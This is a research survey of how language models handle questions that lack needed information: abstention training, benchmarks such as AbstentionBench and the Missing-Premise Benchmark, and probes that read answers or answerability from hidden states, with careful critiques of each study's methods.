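A response that labels a question unanswerable and then answers it scores lower than one that doesn't identify the missing information at all. Length can raise or lower a failed response's score by up to 0.1 points. This adjustment favors shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when the question was answerable.

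The researchers compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same kind of data but only the last part of the reward. They also prompted an untrained copy of the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. The table gives percentages of the unanswerable questions, except for abstention-at-detection, which is a percentage of the detected ones.

| | Detection rate | Overall abstention rate | Abstention-at-detection |
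|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary RL | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3, original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3, prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3, ordinary RL | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

Abstention-at-detection is close to 100 per cent partly because the format requires a model to stop once it has written "unanswerable". The overall abstention rate is a better measure, and by that measure the method helped DeepSeek far more than Qwen3. With the method, Qwen3 detected no more gaps than it had with the prompt, and it still answered 28 per cent of the unanswerable questions. A version of Qwen3 with example responses and length rewards but without the verdict format reached 69.2 per cent abstention, so the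 format may have added only about three points.

The method also made the models abstain on some answerable questions. The original models attempted every such question, while the retrained DeepSeek abstained on 7.6 per cent and the retrained Qwen3 on 5.3 per cent. The reported correct rates fell from 91.8 to 86.8 per cent for DeepSeek and from 97.5 to 93.4 per cent for Qwen3.

The full loss may be larger, because the correct rate may leave out abstentions. It must do so for one intermediate version of Qwen3, which answered 76.8 per cent of the answerable questions but had a correct rate of 89.0 per cent. If the same holds for the final models, they solved about 80 and 88 per cent of all answerable questions. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

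Both kinds of reinforcement learning changed all of the models' weights, but the prompt matched or slightly beat the ordinary kind without changing any. It nearly tripled DeepSeek's abstention rate and more than tripled Qwen3's. These frozen models could evidently abstain in most cases where they detected missing information, but they usually didn't without the instruction.

### Reasoning models and their instruct versions

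Many developers release both a reasoning model and an instruct model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to write a long chain of thought before answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six such pairs, using models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of their 1,000 test questions were school maths problems, some with a variable removed. The rest came from AbstentionBench, so the averages combine questions that lack context with questions that nobody can answer. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as they found a gap.

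Even with this warning, every reasoning model did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The instruct models did better on unanswerable questions overall, because of the results in four of the six pairs. The difference between the two kinds of model was 1.67 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 1.54 to 1.80. A drop from 80 per cent correct to 43 per cent is about that large.

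A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning models abstain less, because the same training tends to improve their answers to answerable questions. But AbstentionBench measures abstention directly, and the reasoning versions did worse there too. Kirichenko and colleagues also cut off the reasoning of one model, s1.1, at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With higher limits it solved more answerable problems, but abstention stayed level or fell. Since the weights were the same, the longer reasoning must have caused the difference. The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

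Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured how early the models' reasoning mentioned that information was missing, using a language model to label the sentences that did so. On unanswerable questions, the first such sentence came within roughly the first quarter of the text, but the models continued reasoning after it. In some of the failures the researchers examined, a model estimated the missing number, for instance by assuming a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated with it.

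*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens when a premise was missing as they did on well-defined questions. They often identified the problem early but were slow to settle on that judgement, and they went back over the question or guessed what the user had meant. Models without reasoning training gave shorter replies and identified the missing premise quickly.

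For comparison, Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 126 people online and analysed the responses of the 83 who passed an attention check. These participants identified unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the participants. However, the participants had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before writing anything, while the models wrote freely. In that respect, the human task was closer to Judge-Then-Solve than to an ordinary conversation.

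### Does shorter reasoning help?

If models notice the gap early and then talk themselves into an answer, rewarding them for stopping sooner might help. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by retraining four small reasoning models with the following reward:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answered or abstained correctly and 0 if not, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model correctly abstains after 40 sentences and first mentions the missing information in the tenth. It wrote three quarters of its reasoning after that point, so it scores 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it had stopped after 12 sentences, it would have scored about 0.92.

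When the reasoning doesn't mention a gap, the last term is zero. A model that answers an unanswerable question without noticing anything wrong therefore receives a reward of 0.5, while one that mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and answers anyway receives 0.125. The reward in Judge-Then-Solve also penalizes a model more for detecting the gap and answering anyway than for failing to detect it.

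After training, the models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points, and their accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points. The paper's abstract gives an average abstention gain of 14.7 per cent. The average length of reasoning on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591.

One of the comparison rewards suggests that models can learn to abstain more without reasoning less. It scored only whether the model had answered or abstained correctly, and reasoning stayed almost as long as before, at 1,170 tokens. Yet it improved abstention on AbstentionBench more than the reward that favours early stopping. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, recall rose from 0.69 to 0.85 with the simpler reward and to 0.77 with the early-stopping one, excluding subjective questions and false premises. The early-stopping reward used fewer tokens and kept accuracy on the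 answerable questions of the same kind at 0.72, against 0.69 with the simpler reward.

The researchers also tried a method that does not change the model's weights. A probe reads the hidden states during reasoning, and once it predicts that the question is unanswerable, the system interrupts the model and instructs it to abstain. On one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, abstention accuracy was 0.792 with the probe and 0.794 without it. The prompt already included an instruction to stop if information was missing, so the probe had less room to improve accuracy.

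### Five kinds of response

A flat "I don't know" is often not the most useful reply when a premise is missing. Tong and colleagues built the Missing-Premise Benchmark to distinguish better alternatives from worse ones. It contains 274 human-checked maths, logic and everyday word problems, all with missing context. GPT-5 sorts each response into one of five types, each with a fixed score. The examples below are invented replies to the contest problem that omits the point values.

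| Type of response | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the gap silently | "Seven." | 0 |
| States an assumption, then answers | "Assuming 5 points for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, seven." | 25 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information." | 50 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "If a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one costs b, (29 + 10b)/(a + b)." | 75 |
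| Asks for the missing premise | "How many points is each answer worth?" | 100 |

GPT-5 had the highest average score of the nine existing models in the comparison, at 20.07. The other eight, all open models or models from the Qwen family, scored between 4 and 12.5. The three acceptable types of response score at least 50, so GPT-5 abstained, gave a conditional answer or asked for the missing premise on at most about 40 per cent of the problems. The share could be much lower, because even a few requests for the premise would raise the average substantially.

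These scores are hard to compare with those of other tests. The order of the five types reflects the researchers' preferences, and some users would find an answer with a clearly stated assumption more helpful than a refusal. Some of the problems are also debatable. One defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for positive integers below 10, then asks for 11. A model that applies the definition anyway gets 28, which is probably what a person who wrote such a question would want. The benchmark counts this answer as a failure because the definition doesn't cover 11.

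The benchmark doesn't show a consistent penalty for reasoning either. Qwen3-235B scored lower when it reasoned first (6.75) than when it answered directly (12.32), but Qwen-Plus scored higher when it reasoned first (7.48, compared with 6.66). The results are limited evidence about the best commercial systems because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and the closed models in AbstentionBench (GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are even older.

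Tong and colleagues also tested models trained only on solvable problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.81 to 8.66, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 29.20 to 5.29. Both models had first been trained on examples that the researchers generated, so the reinforcement learning may have undone a recently learned behavior. Llama 3.1 8B, which did not have that earlier training, rose from 3.28 to 6.18.

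Their own method makes about 30 per cent of the training problems unanswerable and rewards the five types of response in the same order as the benchmark. It raised the three models' scores to between 51.7 and 57.2, where a model that abstained on every problem would score 50. The researchers report that the retrained models ask questions and give conditional answers more often as training continues. However, the same categories determine both the reward and the score, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

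Another result suggests that the models trained only on solvable problems hadn't lost the ability to abstain. On a separate set of unanswerable maths problems, Qwen3-8B's score on the five-type scale dropped from 33.53 to 8.84 after that training. But when the researchers added a line to each prompt telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it refused 72.57 per cent of the problems before the training and 74.11 per cent afterwards. The training made the model less likely to abstain unprompted but barely changed how often it abstained when told it could. These refusal rates cover only unanswerable problems, so they don't show how many solvable ones the model would refuse with the same line.

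## Correct answers that can be read from hidden states but are not given

When a model answers wrongly, its text doesn't reveal whether the right answer was in its hidden state. Researchers can find out with a probe that they score only on the model's mistakes:

1. Run the frozen model on many prompts with known answers, and save the hidden state at the last token of each.
2. Train a probe on part of this collection to predict the right answer.
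3. From the remaining prompts, keep those that the model got wrong.
4. Count how often the probe names the right answer on these.

Step 3 matters because a probe that only predicts what the model is about to write can score well on ordinary prompts, where the model is often right. Such a probe always fails on prompts the model answers incorrectly.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, one led by Hadas Orgad and the other by Zorik Gekhman, which found that researchers could decode answers to factual questions from models' hidden states even when the models did not give those answers. Those answers had to come from the weights. When the prompt supplies the answer, researchers can choose a new one for every trial, so memorising which answer belongs to which question doesn't help a probe.

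### Competing variables

The KEY1 prompts of Karim and colleagues work this way. They call the task "competing variables" and designed the filler to mislead by repeating the rival word ("banana" in the earlier example) 12 times at regular intervals. In a second task, the prompt gives one key three values in turn, and the correct answer is the first. The answer is always one of about 50 single-token words (the candidates), which is why guessing scores 2 per cent.

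The researchers distinguish two kinds of error by comparing scores:

gate gap = best candidate's score − best score of any other token

value gap = right candidate's score − best wrong candidate's score

Suppose "apple" scores 7, "banana" scores 9, and the best token outside the candidates, a comma, scores 5. The gate gap is 4, so the model writes a candidate, but the value gap is −2, so it writes the wrong one. This is a binding error, or Stage 2B in the paper's terms. If the comma scored 10, the gate gap would be −1 and the model would write a comma, which is a gating error, or Stage 2A. (Stage 1 is the assumed earlier step in which the model encodes the right value.)

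About 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were binding errors with 256 tokens of filler, rising to about 97 per cent with 512 or more. These proportions depend heavily on the misleading filler. When the filler was a single token repeated 1,024 times, every error was a gating error. The difficulty also varies by model. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model of similar size, got 99.8 per cent of the competing-variables items right at 1,024 tokens, while Qwen got none right.

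For the probe, the researchers ran 800 trials per condition. They trained a linear classifier on half of them and scored it on the binding errors in the other half. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task and filler length | Model's accuracy | Probe on errors, middle layer | Probe on errors, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing variables, 256 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 73.9 |
| Competing variables, 512 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.0 |
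| First of three values, 256 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 35.4 |
| First of three values, 512 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

The right word became readable at the last position only in the second half of the network, where a model has few layers left to use it. The researchers probed only three depths, including the initial embedding, so the exact layer where this happened is unknown.

### From accuracy to information

Karim and colleagues also express the gap as amounts of information. They use Fano's inequality in a form that turns an accuracy into a minimum amount of information. For M equally likely candidates and an error rate ε,

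I ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

The term ln M is the uncertainty about the right word before anyone sees the answer. The other two terms together are the most uncertainty that can remain afterwards. The term h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong, and ε ln(M − 1) accounts for the uncertainty about which other word is right when the answer is wrong. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

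With 256 tokens of filler, the model's highest-scoring candidate was right in 25.5 per cent of trials. (This exceeds the accuracy of 20.0 per cent because it ignores any higher-scoring token outside the candidates.) For M = 50 and ε = 0.745, the bound is

3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 = 0.445

which the paper rounds to 0.45 nats. The same formula for the probe, with ε = 0.261, gives

3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 = 2.322

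The model's choices therefore carried at least 0.45 nats of information about the right word, out of a possible 3.91. The probe's accuracy corresponds to about 2.32 nats.

Karim and colleagues warn that the second figure is not a formal bound. The formula assumes that all 50 words are equally likely to be the correct answer. That is true by construction over all trials, but may not be among the errors, since a model can fail more often on some words. Dividing one figure by the other would also be misleading, because 0.45 is a minimum and the model may have used more.

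### Patching and restating

The researchers then looked for the components responsible. They paired prompts that had the same keys and values but different filler: random tokens, which let the model succeed, or the misleading kind, which made it fail. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one, a method called activation patching. If m is the score of the right word minus that of its rival, the effect is

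restoration = (m_patched − m_failed) / (m_successful − m_failed)

With a margin of 4 in the successful run, −2 in the failed run and −1 after the patch, restoration is one sixth.

In all three models, the most helpful component among the last eight layers was an attention block, which restored 18 per cent of the lost margin in Qwen, 23 per cent in Llama and 36 per cent in Gemma. The misleading filler apparently causes part of this loss by changing what late attention brings to the last position. That part of the loss is a failure to retrieve the right word properly, not a failure to use it after it has been retrieved.

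The paper also concludes that late MLPs corrupt the right binding, because patching them often gave negative values, as low as −20 per cent in Qwen's last layer. This doesn't follow, because a negative value means that the MLP output from the successful run lowered the right word's margin compared with the output it replaced. If that MLP had caused the failure, replacing its output should have raised the margin.

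Another test restated the right assignment every 128 tokens within the filler. On competing variables with 1,024 tokens, Qwen's score rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can evidently do the task when the evidence is close to the question. But the restatements add evidence to the prompt, so the higher score doesn't show that the model could have used what was already in its hidden state. The researchers designed two controls, one that restates something irrelevant and one that restates the wrong word, but report no results for either.

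### A stricter baseline

Two per cent, which is chance among 50 words, is an easy baseline for the probe to beat. A competing-variables prompt assigns only two of the 50 words to keys, so a probe that detected both words, but not which of them belonged to KEY1, would be right about half the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore compare their probes' accuracy with one divided by the number of possible answers in the prompt.

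By that standard, the 73.9 per cent result still holds. It is based on roughly 200 errors, so its margin over 50 per cent is unlikely to be luck. The 39.0 per cent at 512 tokens does not meet the standard. With three values the threshold is 33 per cent, so 35.4 per cent is barely above it and 12.4 per cent is below. These lower scores do show that some information about the right word reached the last position, but not that the hidden state marked it as the answer.

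Even the best result could come from a probe that learned to pick the earlier or the rarer word, regardless of the question. The question always concerns KEY1, which always comes first, and the filler repeats only the competing key's value.

Ravulapalli and Chadha remove this shortcut. In each prompt, they list several pairs, such as "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue", add distracting text, and then ask for the partner of one randomly chosen key. The probe can find the answer only if the hidden state reflects which key the question named. They run the task on Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved at many points during training.

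After 1,000 training steps, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia got 330 of 400 six-pair prompts wrong. The probe identified the right answer for 75 of those errors, or 23 per cent, compared with 17 per cent expected from chance among the six. By the end of training, after 143,000 steps, the model made 272 errors and the probe identified the right answer for 225 of them, or 83 per cent. A second implementation that shared no analysis code with the first found 95 per cent at the end of training.

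As training reduced the number of errors, the right answer went from mostly unreadable to mostly readable in the hidden states when the model failed. A larger share of the remaining errors therefore fit the description of unused evidence. In the 410-million-parameter version, however, the answer never became reliably readable. OLMo-2, another open model family, shows a similar rise in readability, but the code for those probes is not public, so outsiders can't check the result.

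### Lost before the scores, or outscored

A high probe score on errors seems to imply that the answer gets lost between the hidden state and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. In terms of the fruit example, suppose that "apple" always scores 0, while the score of "banana" depends on which word is right:

| Right answer | Score of "apple" | Score of "banana" | Model writes |
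|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0 | −2 | apple |
| banana | 0 | −1 | apple |

The model is wrong whenever the answer is "banana", although a probe on the hidden state could be right every time. Someone who looked at the score of "banana" could also be right every time, so the scores still contain the needed information. The error arises only because the model writes whichever word scores highest. In the toy example with the third number, the scores did not reflect the evidence at all. A probe tested on errors gives the same result in both situations.

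To tell them apart, the researchers trained one decoder on Pythia's final hidden state and another on the scores of the 25 candidates. If the scores had lost information, the hidden-state decoder should predict better. They found no difference on 193 errors of the fully trained model, where the gap in log loss was −0.007 (95 per cent interval −0.179 to 0.162).

This is weak evidence that the scores retain everything, because both decoders did too badly for a comparison between them to show much about a difference in their inputs. They had only about 20 training examples per answer, and the test prompts used new wording. The decoder using the hidden state was right on 14.0 per cent of the errors and the one using the scores on 18.1 per cent, about what guessing among the six pairs would achieve.

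Other results suggest that the right answer often ranks just below the one the model gives. On the same test prompts, it ranked second in 12 of 232 errors early in training and in 43 of 193 at the end. Ravulapalli and Chadha also had six models follow a variable's value through short Python programs. On the models' errors, the probe recovered the right value at about six to nine times the strict baseline, but it did not beat a reading of the model's own scores for any of the six. In cases like these, the scores are enough to show that the model had a good second choice, without reading the hidden state.

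### Answers that a model has to work out

In the binding tasks, the answer is in the prompt and the model only has to retrieve it. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probed three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the correct option in multiple-choice questions, just before the models answered. The probe for Qwen2.5-7B beat the most-frequent-option baseline by 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, by 18 points on LogiQA, which tests logic, and by 11 points on MathQA, which tests mathematics. For the Llama and OLMo models, probe accuracy on LogiQA and MathQA peaked at 29 to 34 per cent, close to the baselines of 24 and 28 per cent.

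The high score on SciQ doesn't show that models leave correct answers unused, because Wang and colleagues scored all questions, including the many that a model may have been about to answer correctly. The low scores are more informative. When a question takes several steps, a linear probe may find no answer before the model starts writing, so there may be nothing for a small edit to bring out. But the researchers note that the information could still be there in a form their probe can't read.

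Ravulapalli and Chadha found a related problem in a task about the changing contents of boxes. Their probes recovered the initial contents with 54 to 87 per cent accuracy but the current contents with at most 29 per cent. A probe can look successful on such a task by detecting a word that appears in the prompt, even if the model never computed the result.

### A tool needed but not called

A hidden state can also carry information about what a request requires. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied whether models call a calculator or search engine when one is necessary. Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model, so they had each of four models answer every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model on any question it got wrong at least once. Then they offered the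 tool and recorded whether the model called it.

The models' actions did not match this label on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of 4,000 arithmetic problems, and on 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. On arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B failed to call a calculator when it needed one in 39.0 per cent of cases, while Qwen3-8B called one when it didn't need to in 38.2 per cent.

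Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the hidden states whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the two models they traced in detail, most mismatches were cases where the necessity probe was right and the model acted against it. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token. The researchers take this as the reason the need for a tool doesn't lead to a call, but it is weak evidence for that explanation, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

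They also made the model call the tool whenever the necessity probe predicted a need, and blocked the call otherwise. The remaining mismatch is therefore the probe's error rate on new questions. The table adds a rule that never calls a tool, with its mismatch computed from the published counts for all questions. All figures are percentages of questions with a mismatch.

| Model and questions | Model's own choice | Never calling | Following the probe |
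|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 14.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5 | 26.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

The probe beats both alternatives in every row, so the hidden states carry usable information about the need. But the most striking improvement, from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent, arises mostly because Qwen3-8B calls the calculator too often. A rule that ignored the hidden states would have achieved over four fifths of that improvement.

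### Requests that a model misclassifies

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what kind of help a request calls for. It labels each request by whether it needs outside information, whether someone has to process that information, and whether the request changes anything in the world. For example, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and it changes nothing.

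The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three labels right on 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of requests. When the same models were given descriptions of the labels and four examples and asked to classify the requests, they got 54.4 to 69.5 per cent right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right and the model's reply wrong on 29.6 per cent of requests, while the reply was right and the probe wrong on 3.6 per cent.

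This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from 1,600 examples and the models saw only four. Some labels also follow conventions that are easier to learn from examples. For example, a request to find a hotel counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. Choo and colleagues trained three classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without any hidden states from the four models. These classifiers were right 83 to 86 per cent of the time, far more often than the models' replies. For Llama, the best classifier accounts for 18 of the 26 percentage points separating the model's replies from the probe.

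A second test set used misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number in question. The probes fell to between 58 and 62 per cent, but the text classifiers fell to between 36 and 39 per cent. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond the word cues that these classifiers can use. It is less clear whether the models should have been able to put that information into words after four examples.

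### What else a probe could be reading

A probe may learn the task from its training labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that learns arbitrary labels easily has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on the real task is little evidence about the model. Neither Karim and colleagues nor Ravulapalli and Chadha report a control task. Memorising words is a smaller worry in their experiments, because the right answer changes from trial to trial and the probes are linear. The random choice of key also prevents the probe from learning a rule such as "take the first value".

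Confidence is harder to rule out, because a model's probability for its most likely next token tends to be lower when it is about to make a mistake, and a probe may just recover that number. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much this matters for probes that predict a model's loss on each token of ordinary text. He ranked the tokens by probe score and by loss, removed from both rankings whatever the model's top probability and the length of the hidden-state vector could predict, and correlated what remained. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation fell from 0.549 to 0.282. Across 13 models, these controls removed an average of 57.7 per cent of the original correlation.

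The remaining correlation in GPT-2 was not an artefact of the probe's training, because the controlled correlation dropped to 0.014 when Carmichael shuffled the labels. With the original labels, it fell to 0.196 when he also controlled for how widely the model spread its probability over all possible tokens.

Subtracting 57.7 per cent from the other results would be wrong, because a single confidence value can't indicate which of six words is right and so can't explain a probe that identifies the right word. The corresponding control for that kind of probe is the full set of candidate scores, which Ravulapalli and Chadha used. Confidence is a much better explanation for a probe that predicts whether a model will fail, which is what the tool-necessity label of Cheng and colleagues records.

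In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from a model's hidden states on trivia questions, before it answered, and used each question's score along that direction to predict whether the answer would be right. On new topics such as birth years, the score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's stated confidence or a classifier trained on the question's text. Where models replied "I don't know" unprompted, those replies were strongly associated with the score. The researchers conclude that the direction also captures confidence. It failed to predict success on school maths problems.

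The table shows which checks accompany the main results of each study.

| Study | What the probe predicts | Scored on errors alone | Check for word cues | Check against the model's scores or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | The right word | Yes | None | None |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | The right word | Yes | Baseline of answers present in the prompt | Decoder trained on the candidate scores |
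| Wang and colleagues | The right option | No | Swapped prompt templates | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the model needs a tool | No | None | None |
| Choo and colleagues | What a request requires | No | Text classifiers and misleading wording | None |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Whether the answer will be right | No | Classifier trained on the question's text | Confidence stated in words |

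In Pythia-1.4B, Carmichael found almost no signal of coming errors beyond confidence. The controlled correlation was about 0.10, below the level he treats as detectable. Yet Ravulapalli and Chadha could read the right word on most late errors in the same model. A hidden state can apparently contain the right answer without a readable warning that the model is about to give a different one.

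## Reading from hidden states whether the information suffices

Whether a prompt contains enough information should be easier to read from a hidden state than the answer itself, because there are only two possibilities. The label is also the same for every model, since it depends only on the passage and the question. The simplest way to read it is with the sufficiency direction. The full procedure has six steps:

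1. Collect questions with passages, some sufficient and some not, and label each one. Lavi and colleagues used 1,200 per dataset, half of each kind.
2. Run the frozen model on every item and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at every layer. At this point the model has processed the passage and the question but has not written anything.
3. At each layer, subtract the average for the insufficient inputs from the average for the sufficient ones, and scale the result to length 1.
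4. Choose one layer, using separate items.
5. Score a new input by taking the dot product of its hidden state with the direction at that layer.
6. Set a threshold, again on separate items, and judge inputs that score below it insufficient.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two numbers, and there are four labelled inputs:

| Input | Passage | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
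| 1 | Sufficient | (5, 3) | 5.8 |
| 2 | Sufficient | (3, 5) | 5.4 |
| 3 | Insufficient | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| 4 | Insufficient | (−2, 2) | −0.4 |

The sufficient inputs average (4, 4) and the insufficient ones (0, 1), so the difference is (4, 3). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). Input 1 scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, and the other scores follow the same way.

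Luo and colleagues set the threshold at the median score, which here is 3.5, halfway between 1.6 and 5.4. A new input with hidden state (4, 2) scores 4.4 and counts as sufficient. Another with (1, 4) scores 3.2 and counts as insufficient, but this second result depends on how the threshold is chosen. With a threshold of 3.1, halfway between the average scores of the two groups (5.6 and 0.6), the same input would count as sufficient.

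Setting the threshold at the median requires no labels but assumes that half of the inputs are insufficient, as they are by construction in the test sets. If only one passage in ten were insufficient, this threshold would still reject half of all passages. Lavi and colleagues use labelled validation items instead. For each threshold, they calculate the share of unanswerable questions it catches and the share of answerable ones it wrongly flags, then pick the threshold whose pair of shares is closest to (1, 0).

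The direction does not depend on how much the hidden states vary within each group. In the example, the first number gets more weight than the second because the group averages differ by 4 in the first and by 3 in the second. If the first number also varied widely from passage to passage within each group, a logistic regression would give it less weight, but subtracting the averages would produce the same direction. This is one reason to expect a trained classifier to do better than this direction on the dataset it was trained on.

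### Choosing the layer

A model with 32 layers yields 32 candidate directions, and more if the researcher considers several token positions. One could keep the candidate that classifies best. Lavi and colleagues choose by steering instead. Their prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer, and in both of their models this word begins with the token "un". They add each candidate, pointing towards "insufficient", to the hidden states of validation items and let the remaining layers run. If p is the probability that the model then gives to "un" as its next token, the candidate's score is the average over all items of

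ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.2 contributes −1.39 and one of 0.9 contributes 2.20. The candidate with the highest average wins.

Luo and colleagues use the same kind of measurement but choose the layer at which the response rises fastest. If the averages at layers 14 to 18 were −6, −5, −1, 0 and 0.5, Lavi and colleagues would choose layer 18, while Luo and colleagues would choose layer 16, where the response jumps by 4. Both rules favour a layer where the direction affects the rest of the network. A rule based on classification alone might pick a layer where the two groups are easy to separate but nothing later depends on the difference.

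Lavi and colleagues chose layers near the middle of the network. For Llama 3 8B, they chose layer 16 of 32 and the last token position on all four of their datasets. For Gemma 3 12B, they chose layer 26 or 27 of 48. Combining the two best directions from different layers and positions barely helped.

### The first probes for answerability

The approach grew out of Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, who asked whether models represent a question as unanswerable while they are making up an answer to it. They tested three instruction-trained models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, both mentioned earlier, and on Natural Questions (NQ), which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs. To make an NQ question unanswerable, they replaced the paragraph containing the answer with the most similar other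 paragraph from the same article.

They trained a logistic regression on 800 examples per dataset, using the hidden state in the last layer at the first generated token. They also compared two prompts, one that only asked for an answer and one that hinted that the question might have none. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

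The table gives the range of F1 scores, in per cent, across the three models for detecting unanswerable questions. The last column gives the F1 of a rule that calls every question unanswerable, computed from the published size of each test set.

| Dataset | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, prompt with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
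| NQ | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, the models almost always answered, yet the probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Hinting that a question might be unanswerable greatly changed the replies but hardly changed the probe's score, except for one model on MuSiQue. So the signal doesn't depend on the prompt raising that possibility. The same probe scored between 15 and 48 on the initial embeddings, which carry no context.

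The NQ results are much weaker evidence than those on the other two datasets. About 69 per cent of the NQ test questions are unanswerable, so the constant rule of calling every question unanswerable already scores 81.6, and the probe scores only four to six points higher.

When the prompt included the hint, reading the hidden state had little advantage over reading the reply. On SQuAD 2.0, the replies of all three models scored slightly higher than the probe. The probe clearly outperformed the replies only on MuSiQue. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3 per cent.

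Slobodkin and colleagues then tested whether the signal affects the output. They changed the last-layer hidden states of one model, Flan-UL2, as little as possible while making the averages for the two kinds of question equal, so that no linear classifier could tell them apart. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 score of the model's own replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1 to 82.0 per cent, so the change was not perfectly targeted. Because no layers follow the last one, the experiment provides little evidence about how a signal in the middle of the network affects the reply.

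### One direction instead of a trained classifier

Lavi and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with the difference of averages and used the middle layers instead of the last one. They used SQuAD 2.0, Slobodkin and colleagues' versions of NQ and MuSiQue, and RepLiQA. The RepLiQA documents were written by people specially for the dataset and can't be found on the web, so a model can't answer the questions from memory.

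The table compares four methods, each set up and tested on the same dataset. The figures are macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions and for detecting answerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, the direction in Llama had an F1 of 82.3 on unanswerable questions and 83.2 on answerable ones. A rule that always gave the same answer would do badly, since one of its two F1 scores would be zero.

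| Model and dataset | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, "unanswerable" offered | Trained classifier | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD 2.0 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, RepLiQA | 48.4 | 68.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, NQ | 68.9 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 78.6 |
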